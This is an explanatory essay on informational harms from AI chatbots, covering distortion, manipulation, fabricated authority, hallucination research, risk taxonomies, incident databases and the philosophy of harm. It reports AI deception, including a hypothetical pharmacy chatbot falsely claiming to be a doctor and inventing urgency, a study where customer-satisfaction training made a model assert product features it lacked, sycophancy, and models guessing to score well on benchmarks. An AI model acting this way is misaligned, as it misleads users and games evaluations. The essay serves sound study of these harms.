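# Informational harms from AI systems: manipulation, distortion and fabricated authority

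## What counts as an informational harm

Informational harm is damage to a person's or a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and make informed decisions. People have long harmed one another this way through gossip, advertising and propaganda. AI systems, particularly chatbots, can now do it too, often in ordinary conversations.

Suppose a delivery driver asks a pharmacy's chatbot about an older type of allergy tablet. The chatbot might correctly say that the tablet relieves sneezing and itching, but not mention that it makes many people drowsy. It might warn him that his allergy could turn dangerous any night now, and that only the pharmacy's premium bundle, on sale until midnight, will keep him safe. Or, if he hesitates, it might falsely claim to be a doctor with twenty years in an allergy clinic. The same chatbot could give all of these answers, even in a single conversation.

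Leaving out the drowsiness is *distortion*, a departure from an accurate picture through error, omission, framing, overstatement or flattery, whether or not anyone intends it. Nothing in the answer was false, but *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) points out that omitting critical information can create a harmful false belief just as an untrue answer can.

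The scare about the allergy is *manipulation*. Persuasion is any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The pharmacy could have sold the same bundle by rational persuasion, using facts and reasons the driver could inspect and reject, such as what is in the box and what it costs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes the same distinction but counts only deliberate attempts, and it treats deception (deliberately causing a false belief) as a special case of manipulation. Others use the term "deception" more loosely. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues were willing to apply it whenever a model's output causes a false belief in a user, even unintentionally.

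The invented doctor is an example of *fabricated authority*, a false appearance of credibility made from invented sources, credentials or identities. It is also a false statement, so it overlaps with distortion, and in a sales pitch it would serve manipulation. It deserves a separate name because a driver who thinks a doctor is answering gives more weight to everything else the system says, true or false.

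*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines a harm as a "physical, psychological or other form of damage" that results from using such a system. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", a phrase taken from the Society for Risk Analysis. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot misleads a van driver about a tablet that causes drowsiness. A crash was a risk before the pharmacy switched the chatbot on, and it becomes a harm if the driver takes the tablet, falls asleep and hits a wall. The boundary is harder to find with beliefs. Scholars disagree over whether a driver who reads the leaflet in time and leaves the van at home has still been harmed by being misled (a process harm), or whether only a loss such as the crash would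 count (an outcome harm).

### How a chatbot produces its answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to estimate which token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, is likely to come next. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model produces a probability distribution, from which the software draws tokens to make up the text. The user's prompt shifts those probabilities. But a likely sentence may be false. In an example from Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 report, a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well rate "Leila owns a cat" as a reasonable sentence. Presenting such an invention as fact is usually called *hallucination*. Many current products also fetch documents for the model to draw on, which gives the answer some basis, but the wording is still generated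 the same way.

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters mark which sample answers they prefer and the training makes similar answers more likely. This step does much to turn a text predictor into a courteous assistant. It also rewards whatever pleases the raters, which can include agreeing with them, so it can feed *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) note in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that the raters rarely represent the wider population. Finally, the company behind the product puts a system prompt ahead of every conversation, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. The pharmacy could use it to tell the chatbot always to mention side effects, and also to bring up the premium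 bundle whenever a customer hesitates. Someone who reads only the finished answer usually cannot tell whether a fault in it came from the training text, the raters or the pharmacy's instructions.

### Who can be harmed

Informational harms can also affect people other than the user. A drowsy van driver endangers cyclists who have never used a chatbot, and if the invented doctor had been given a real allergist's name, that allergist's reputation would have been at risk too. Organisations face the same reputational risk. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, describes how Apple suspended its AI-generated summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained about false notifications that carried the BBC's brand. Şimşek argues that readers tend to blame the newsroom whose name they see, not the software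 that garbled the story.

The public at large can suffer too. Weidinger and colleagues cite an AI-generated image that spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened. The US stock market dipped briefly. Other harm to the public is slower and harder to date. People in court have dismissed real recordings as synthetic, which would hardly have been plausible before convincing fakes existed. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "reality fatigue" in which people who have met too many realistic fabrications withdraw from news and civic life. These people may hold no false beliefs, but they are less ready to accept true things on good evidence. This is why the definition of informational harm refers to an ability rather than just counting false beliefs.

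### How the category entered the lists of AI risks

Researchers had worried about false machine-written text for years before anyone included it in a catalogue of risks. The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, was an early catalogue that did. The group finished its work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area, "Misinformation Harms", covered misinforming a single person, material harm such as an injury after bad medical advice, and a loss of shared trust in a community. Another, confusingly named "Information Hazards", covered leaks of private or sensitive information, much of it true, which is nearly the opposite problem.

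The report illustrated its risks with short made-up dialogues, and several of them show fabricated authority, though the report had no heading for it. It classed an invented study recommending "physical escalation" in a quarrelling marriage as misinformation. It put a chatbot presenting itself as a fully qualified therapist under "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", as a case of users trusting a humanlike machine too much. The van driver's doctor would have come under the same heading. An email in which the model posed as a relative to get someone's bank details was listed under "Malicious Uses".

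In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues limited the misinformation area to cases "without malicious intent of the user" and left deliberate falsehood to malicious uses. They also gave manipulation in conversation a separate entry under human-computer interaction. They classed it as "anticipated", their term for a risk they thought likely but that nobody had yet observed in language models. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues moved persuasion and manipulation to a new area, "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", and cited a news report of a real case in which an AI assistant had persuaded someone to harm themselves.

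The 2022 taxonomy became the starting point for a much larger catalogue, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Their "Misinformation" domain has two parts. The first covers systems that "inadvertently generate or spread incorrect or deceptive information". The second covers pollution of the information ecosystem, where personalised falsehoods leave people without a shared picture of reality. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the MIT taxonomy to define the risks that 272 specialists judged in a Delphi study, a survey that gathers expert judgement over several rounds.

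### Where the lists disagree

False information has a fairly settled home in these catalogues. Manipulation and impersonation do not.

| List | False or misleading information | Manipulation | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Misinformation | Human-computer interaction; malicious uses if a person directs it | Malicious uses |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Misinformation, if the user means no harm | Human-computer interaction; malicious uses if a person directs it | Malicious uses |
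| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Misinformation | Human autonomy and integrity; malicious use for campaigns aimed at public opinion | Malicious use |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024 | Societal and cultural | Psychological; political and economic for political messages | Autonomy |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Misinformation | Malicious actors and misuse; AI system safety where the danger lies in the model's capabilities | Malicious actors and misuse |

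Other lists group these harms differently. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for detecting manipulative AI behaviour, puts dangerous medical advice under physical harm, deception under autonomy harm and election misinformation under societal harm, so the van driver's one conversation would fall into several of its categories. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) lists loss of autonomy as one type of harm from persuasion, alongside psychological harm, privacy harm and others. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, has only three categories. It places fraud, defamation and manipulation under malicious use (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). It classes unreliable output as a malfunction and risks to human autonomy as systemic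 (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

Much of this disagreement comes from classifying harms by different criteria. "Malicious use" describes who caused the harm and why, "autonomy" and "physical" describe what the victim lost, and "misinformation" describes the content of the message. A single event can have all of these features. Slattery and colleagues tried to separate them by using one taxonomy for causes and another for effects, but the word "inadvertently" in their misinformation domain brings intention back into the taxonomy of effects. They also acknowledge that some risks span several domains.

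Anyone who measures informational harm by looking only under "misinformation" will miss most manipulation and nearly all impersonation. A panel that ranks "false or misleading information" against "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" asks its experts to compare two things that often happen in the same conversation. The categories are also still changing. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which derived its taxonomy from Reddit comments, needed three of its own headings to match MIT's entry on fraud and manipulation, and one of those headings was about plagiarism.

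*The Generative AI Paradox* proposes making "epistemic integrity" (roughly, the soundness of the ways people come to know things) an explicit category that cuts across the others. This is close to the idea of informational harm. Such a category overlaps with others, since a scam that uses a cloned voice is both an informational and a financial harm. The overlap seems worth accepting for the questions of what goes wrong in a person's judgement and how to test for it.

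### What "before deployment" means and who decides

Deployment means putting a system into use, after developers have chosen the training data, trained the model and tested it. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause, 62 percent arose after deployment and 13 percent before it; the rest spanned both stages or had no clear timing. Informational harms mostly arise after deployment, because an answer can't mislead people until they read it, but many of the choices that could prevent these harms come earlier. The stages also overlap. Companies keep monitoring, retraining and updating a model after release, and a pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt without anyone considering it a launch.

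Three parties influence whether and how an AI system is used. The developer trains the model and decides whether to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. The deploying company, in this case the pharmacy, picks the model, writes the system prompt and decides what customers may use it for. Sometimes one firm does both jobs. A regulator can set conditions in advance, demand evidence or forbid a use, depending on its legal powers.

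The decisions of AI developers and the companies that deploy their models depend on each other, because the same test result can be acceptable in one product and not in another. Weidinger and colleagues argue that a given rate of factual error matters more in a tool that delivers news than in one for creative writing, because people take news as a source of truth. They therefore want developers to test early and disclose the results, so that companies using the model can judge whether it suits their purpose. They also want organisations that deploy AI to be able to delay or stop a release, or to suspend a system already in use. If developers and deployers don't share information, a developer may not know that a pharmacy is using its model to advise van drivers about allergy tablets, and the pharmacy may not know how often the model leaves out a side effect.

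However testing duties are divided, timing remains a problem. Early test results can still change the design, but they predict what the system will do less accurately than later results, which come when less can be changed. Weidinger and colleagues call this Collingridge's dilemma and conclude that testing has to happen repeatedly, including after release. Someone must also decide what counts as safe enough, because measurement can't settle it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that these thresholds need a legitimate source, such as expert groups or democratic institutions, and a process that includes the people the system may affect.

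## How informational harm differs from technical error

A technical error is a difference between what a system produces and what it should have produced. Informational harm affects people and can happen with or without a technical error.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. These errors misled nobody because Kalai knows when he was born.

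True statements can do more damage than false ones. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote that a fund had "demonstrated strong returns" and left out its high risks. A fact-checker would pass that sentence, but a saver could still lose money on a fund she would have avoided had she known the risks.

An error does the most harm when somebody acts on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes an Air Canada passenger who asked the airline's chatbot about special discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. He acted on the answer, and Air Canada was held liable for the bad advice. Other cases are harder to classify. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it made up a story that he had murdered his children. He knew the story was false, but a neighbour or an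 employer who asked the same question could have believed it.

An error usually leads to a loss only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it without checking. How often that happens depends on the reader and the setting as much as on the model. A wrong answer about whether a medicine causes drowsiness is harmless to a pharmacist testing the chatbot but dangerous to a van driver about to start a shift. Counting errors therefore doesn't measure harm. The US standards agency NIST lists "confabulation", its word for hallucination, separately from "information integrity".

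### Why models state falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucination to both stages of training. They prove that the "base model" from the first stage, before any human feedback, would generally produce some falsehoods even if its training text were entirely true.

The proof compares writing true statements with a job that looks easier, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them drawn from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. A language model can do the sorting with a simple rule: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Any falsehood that gets past the cutoff is one that the model would itself write with at least that probability. A model that sorts badly must therefore also write falsehoods fairly often.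 In symbols:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E the number of false ones, so V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at the cutoff. If V/E and δ are both tiny and the model would misclassify 10 percent of the statements when sorting valid from false, it must write falsehoods at least about 20 percent of the time. The first stage of training tends to make δ small because it rewards probabilities that match the text. A base model that never made errors would have to be badly calibrated, meaning its probabilities would not match the real frequencies.

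Models have the most trouble telling true statements from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model can only learn the date from text that states it. Einstein's birthday appears in many places and models seldom get it wrong, but someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They build on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

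Some errors have technical causes. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model processes text as tokens, not letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps before answering, spelled the word out and found the one D. Models can also repeat mistakes from their training text.

Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Developers could use the second stage of training to move a model toward this behavior, and this stage does reduce some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues blame much of the remaining problem on how the field scores its tests.

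Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a model has any chance of being right. With a 20 percent chance, a guess has an expected score of 0.2 points. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the test-setter wants a model to have before it answers. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). At 60 percent confidence, a guess then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain.

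| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score if wrong answers cost nothing | Expected score if wrong answers cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is training it to guess rather than admit uncertainty. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would not help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. They want the existing tests to state the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucination, but guessing still improves its score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

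The proposal improves how error is measured, but it doesn't measure harm. Its rule deducts the same number of points for a wrong birthday as for a wrong dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world damage, but they reject this as impractical because the damage depends on the problem, the application and the users.

### How often current models guess

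The testing company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) complained at the launch, much as Kalai and colleagues did, that if wrong answers aren't penalized, models have an incentive to attempt every question, and labs have an incentive to train them to do so. The first version had 6,000 questions, which an AI agent wrote from academic and industry sources. The company has since dropped the questions that had become too easy.

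Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent at its highest effort setting in November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. The first figure therefore does not mean that most of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59 percent, while another answers only 50 correctly but has a rate of 4 percent. The first model knows more, but it gives about 15 wrong answers and the second gives 2. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, while LFM3-1.7B,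 a very small model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8 percent.

Artificial Analysis combines knowledge and guessing in a single score from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals leave it unchanged. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. This resembles a one-point penalty in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, where answering improves a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. A pharmacy might reasonably want a much higher threshold for questions about medicines.

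Other companies' hallucination rates may measure something different. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its published rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 percent within about three hours on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Neither figure is comparable with the 59 percent, which is for a later model and uses a different measure.

A test of hallucination rate also misses errors of omission. A chatbot that correctly says a tablet relieves sneezing but never mentions that it can cause drowsiness could have a perfect score. On a separate test of questions about software, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts.

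### Whether the fault is indifference to truth

Kalai and colleagues describe a hallucination as typically a guess made without the necessary knowledge. Others think inaccuracy is only a symptom and the underlying fault is indifference to truth. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1986 essay *On Bullshit* describes bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter cares about the effect on the audience, and some of what he says may happen to be right.

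Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied this to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth without a hidden agenda, from "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives. If they are right, even a correct answer from a chatbot can be bullshit, because the same indifferent process produced it.

An obvious objection to calling a language model's output bullshit is that the model has no attitude to truth. Indifference is a failing in a person who could care, but a program that computes likely tokens may be incapable of either caring or being indifferent. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT was bullshitting, not hallucinating. They accept that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define its bullshit by the intent of its designers. The concept of soft bullshit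 also avoids the objection, because it requires no motive, but the charge is then rather weak, since it would also apply to a machine that strung random words together.

Liang and colleagues disagree with Bergstrom and Ogbunu and defend applying Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to the model itself. They call the outcomes a system prioritises its "effective intent" and its internal representation of reality its "effective belief". Whether or not these terms are apt, researchers can test whether a model's claims follow the probabilities it assigns.

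The "Bullshit Index" measures whether a model's claims depend on what it rates as true. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement is true and record the probability it gives to "true". They then record whether the model asserts or denies the statement when talking to a user. The index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probabilities and the claims. If a model asserts what it rates as likely and denies what it rates as unlikely, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar would have an r close to −1, and its index would also be close to 0, because its claims still depend on the probabilities. An index close to 1 means that the claims are nearly uncorrelated with the probabilities. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake from its training text therefore gets a low score, although its answer is false.

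In the main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helped a customer choose among three products. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the feature was missing, or gave it no information about the feature. They tested Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases before this training and 84.5 percent after. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the figures were 11.8 and 67.9 percent. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Customers' ratings also rose, with more than 80 percent of answers getting the top mark.

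Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. Better knowledge helps a model that lacks a fact but does little for one that has the fact and says something else.

The researchers then looked at which kinds of misleading language led to bad purchases in this shop. Before the training, paltering (using true statements to mislead) and unverified claims did similar damage, lowering the value of the customer's choice by 0.49 and 0.58 on their scale. After the training, paltering did more damage than unverified claims, rising to 0.89 while unverified claims stayed roughly the same at 0.53.

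These results don't show that every current chatbot has been trained to behave the same way. The before-and-after comparisons used two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which were old by 2026, and a form of training that rewarded quick satisfaction in a setting where honesty could disappoint. An AI judge labelled the misleading language, and its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 70 to 90 percent of the time, but the humans agreed poorly with one another. The probability a model gives to a multiple-choice answer is also only a stand-in for belief.

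In a further experiment, Liang and colleagues asked a wider range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, much as a pharmacy's chatbot does. Changing whose interests the models were asked to serve made empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, paltering and unverified claims more common, even though the models' knowledge stayed the same.

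### Errors and harms in 499 incidents

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University separated errors from harms in 499 real incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. For each incident, they recorded the failure mode, meaning how the system, its makers or its users went wrong, and separately the harm that resulted. An incident could have several failure modes and up to two harms, so the totals exceed 499.

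Hallucination was a failure mode in 56 incidents (about one in nine), and malicious use was one in 198 (two in five). The researchers recorded 84 informational harms, a category they also label "Misinformation". Of these, 68 were the spread of misconceptions or false beliefs, 10 were pollution of the information ecosystem, and 6 were loss of trust in public information.

As in the earlier catalogues, impersonation and manipulation are listed under other headings. Li and colleagues put 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft under "Autonomy" and 95 cases of political manipulation or interference under "Political & Economic". Many of these needed no technical error. When a fraudster clones an executive's voice to order a payment, the software works as the fraudster intended, and a more accurate clone would make the fraud easier.

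Most incidents hurt someone who was not using the system, such as the person a deepfake imitated, and these harms came mostly from malicious or undisclosed use. Hallucination was the failure mode most often associated with harm to users. Testing whether a model states facts correctly therefore mainly protects its users.

Court filings that cite invented cases involve two failures. The model makes up the cases, which Li and colleagues coded as hallucination, and the user submits them without checking, which they coded as improper use. Either a more accurate model or a more careful lawyer could prevent the harm. One Canadian lawyer said she had not realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate, so a clear warning might have helped too.

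The 499 incidents are only those that people reported, so they are probably not representative. A celebrity deepfake makes the news more easily than a driver who takes the wrong tablet. Companies have little incentive to publish the faults they find in testing, and employees or students may hide their use of AI. The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they tend to miss harms that build up over months, such as over-reliance on AI, which appears only once in the collection.

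The coding involved some guesswork too. Where a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers coded the worst case. In one incident a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down, and they assumed this was the wrong decision. If there were more than two harms, they kept the two they judged most severe. Li and colleagues treat the links between failure modes and harms as correlations, so nobody can use the figures to estimate how likely a hallucination is to hurt someone. Malicious use outnumbers hallucination by more than three to one in the reports, but the gap may partly reflect how newsworthy deepfakes are.

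### What better accuracy changes

A more accurate chatbot would not have misled the Air Canada passenger, and greater accuracy would have kept some invented cases out of court filings. But it would not have stopped the voice clones, and it might not have made the assistant mention the fund's risks.

Li, Yi and Chen argue that the pursuit of accuracy can itself cause harm, which they call the "accuracy paradox". People who find that a system is nearly always right may stop checking it and miss the errors that remain. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 wrong answers in every 100 and its users catch 8 of them, leaving 2 that they believe. An improved version gives only 4 wrong answers in every 100, but its users trust it more and catch just 1, so they believe 3, one more than before.

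These numbers are invented, and the effect occurs only if checking declines faster than errors do. If users of the improved version still caught 3 of its 4 errors, they would be better off than before. Li, Yi and Chen argue for the effect but don't measure what users do. Their argument is a good reason to study how people check answers, but not to prefer a less accurate model, and they say developers should keep improving accuracy.

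Extending the word "hallucination" to cover flattery, oversimplification and a false impression of consensus draws attention to problems that accuracy scores miss. But it makes the word less useful for deciding what to fix, since a database of verified facts might correct invented dates without reducing flattery.

One remedy they favour is for models to express uncertainty, which fits the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. If a pharmacy chatbot answers "I don't know" when its confidence is low, the van driver has a reason to ask the pharmacist that question, even if he has stopped checking the chatbot's other answers.

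## Whether being misled is a harm in itself

Suppose the van driver returns to the pharmacy's chatbot for a box of the old allergy tablets, which make many people drowsy. The pharmacy earns more on a newer brand. The chatbot falsely tells him that it is a doctor, that an allergy like his can turn dangerous overnight, and that the newer tablets will sell out by midnight. He pays £3 extra for the newer brand and never finds out that the chatbot wasn't a doctor. The newer tablets don't make him sleepy, and he drives safely all summer. On the old tablets he would have fallen asleep at the wheel in June.

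It isn't obvious whether the chatbot harmed him. His nose is clear and he has no complaint, but many people would still feel that the pharmacy wronged him.

### Comparing him with how he would have been

On the counterfactual account of harm, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful for someone overall if and only if he is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen than he is as a result of it. The closest possible world is the one that differs least from ours apart from the missing event. If the driver buys the old tablets in that world, he crashes in June, so the lies did him no harm and in fact benefited him greatly, at a cost of £3.

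But the closest world might be one where the chatbot answers honestly. It would have warned him about drowsiness, he would have chosen the newer brand anyway, and his summer would have been the same. On that comparison the lies are still harmless, but they did him no good either. Counterfactual accounts of harm are the dominant ones, but the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that they get most standard cases wrong, as LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) reports. In most such cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor true that he wouldn't have been. Chatbots illustrate this well, because they choose their words partly at random and there may be no fact about what they would have written instead.

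This account has two older problems, pre-emption and omission. Suppose the newer tablets were worthless, and a rival pharmacy's chatbot would have told him the same lies and sold him the same box an hour later. He would have been no better off without the first chatbot, so on this account it did him no harm, even though the pharmacy took his money for worthless tablets. Suppose instead that a shop assistant thinks of giving him a free box and decides against it. He is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but few people would call that a harm. Because the account doesn't distinguish withholding a gift from injuring someone, it is also hard to apply to a chatbot that leaves out a side effect.

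De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that both problems arise because the counterfactual account is supposed to be neutral between theories of what makes a life go well, but isn't. The driver's case supports her argument. He lost only £3 if being well off means being healthy, safe and solvent. If it also includes knowing who is advising you, he lost something in that respect, even though he gained overall. The counterfactual comparison can't show which theory is right.

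Some philosophers define harm without the comparison. On Seana Shiffrin's account, as Rabenberg describes it in *Harm*, a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it causes "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" with his will. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, also observes that preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing a comparable or even greater benefit. If she is right, the driver's safe summer might not cancel a harm done to him along the way. But this matters only if he was harmed, and a mistaken belief about who was typing hardly causes so serious a conflict with his will.

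### Whether he has a stake in the truth

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg uses a definition common in legal philosophy, that to harm a person is to invade one of his interests by blocking or thwarting it. A person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out.

On this view, someone can be harmed without ever learning of it. Feinberg imagines that somebody spreads a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They scorn and mock him, and he never hears of it. He is still harmed, because he has an interest in having a good reputation as well as in avoiding embarrassment. Classical utilitarians disagree, because they measure well-being by experience. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that, for them, an unfulfilled desire does no harm to a person who never becomes aware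 of it.

Feinberg replies that people want things to happen in the world and don't just want pleasant states of mind. Success feels good because we believe we have got what we wanted. He argues that we could never have this feeling if we valued what we wanted only for the feeling.

So the driver's ignorance doesn't settle the matter. The harder task is to find an interest that the chatbot invaded. It served his health, and he got something for his £3. He may also have an interest in honest dealing, but for Feinberg an interest of this kind requires a deep-rooted, stable want with some reasonable hope of fulfilment, not just a passing wish. The same lie would then harm a driver who prides himself on never falling for a sales pitch, but not one who only cares about his nose.

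Feinberg also recognises welfare interests, which are interests in what a person needs whatever his goals are. People have an interest in their health, for example, whether they want it or not. The ability to form accurate beliefs seems to belong on the same list. One lie usually does little to that ability, but this driver now believes that a doctor sits behind the chat window, and he'll trust it the next time he asks about a medicine. His judgement about whom to trust is now worse, and it stays worse even if he never asks again. That seems to be the best argument that the chatbot harmed him, and it doesn't depend on his pride or on bad luck later.

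In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank and believed it was real. He expected most of us to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. If contact with reality is part of living well, the driver's life is slightly worse for being misled.

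But the machine replaces a whole life, not just one adviser as the pharmacy did. People might also refuse the machine because they don't want to leave their families behind. And if every false belief made a life go worse, the driver would be harmed whenever he misremembered a football score, and informational harm would include ordinary error.

The best answer is to weigh a false belief by what the person has staked on it. A woman who spends two years confiding in a friend whom a chatbot invented has lost a great deal, even if she dies content. The driver has lost much less, and the false belief about the football score no longer counts as a harm. This answers the objection, but it means giving up the claim that misleading someone always harms them.

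### Whether the decision was his own

Some philosophers locate the harm in the decision itself. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, start from Joseph Raz's ideal of autonomy, which is that "people should make their own lives". They define manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. It can steer people towards ends they haven't chosen or get them to act for reasons that aren't really theirs. The driver's ends were his own, since he wanted to breathe freely and stay awake, but the influence affected his reasons. If a friend asks why he changed tablets, he'll explain his own decision wrongly, saying that a doctor warned him and stocks were running out.

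Susser and colleagues describe a well-meaning manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man ends up healthier and perhaps richer, but the manipulator has also made him "opaque to himself". Susser and colleagues count this as a harm, but accept that a benefit can outweigh it, for example when manipulation is the only way to save someone in immediate danger. The chatbot's lies did prevent a crash, but the pharmacy can't use that to justify them, because it was trying to get the £3.

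Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be fully autonomous and manipulated at once. They imagine Cordula, who uses an app called Breakthrough to free herself from social convention. The app reminds her of her goals and prompts her to question them. She stops seeing several old friends so that she can train for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses the change. According to Klenk and Hancock, she is autonomous by the leading theories, yet the app seems to have manipulated her.

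Cordula's story is a weak example because the app openly does what she installed it to do, and Susser and colleagues would probably deny that it manipulates her. Klenk and Hancock's more general point is stronger. Whenever a person endorses a choice, as the driver completely endorses his new tablets, we can ask how he came to endorse it, and then ask the same about that, without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses another challenge from Sarah Buss, who argues that manipulation doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. One possible reply is that false beliefs still reduce a kind of autonomy, because they make people less able to reach the ends they have chosen. This reply can explain the harm to a driver who is misled and crashes, but not why it would be a harm to mislead a driver who still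 gets exactly what he wanted.

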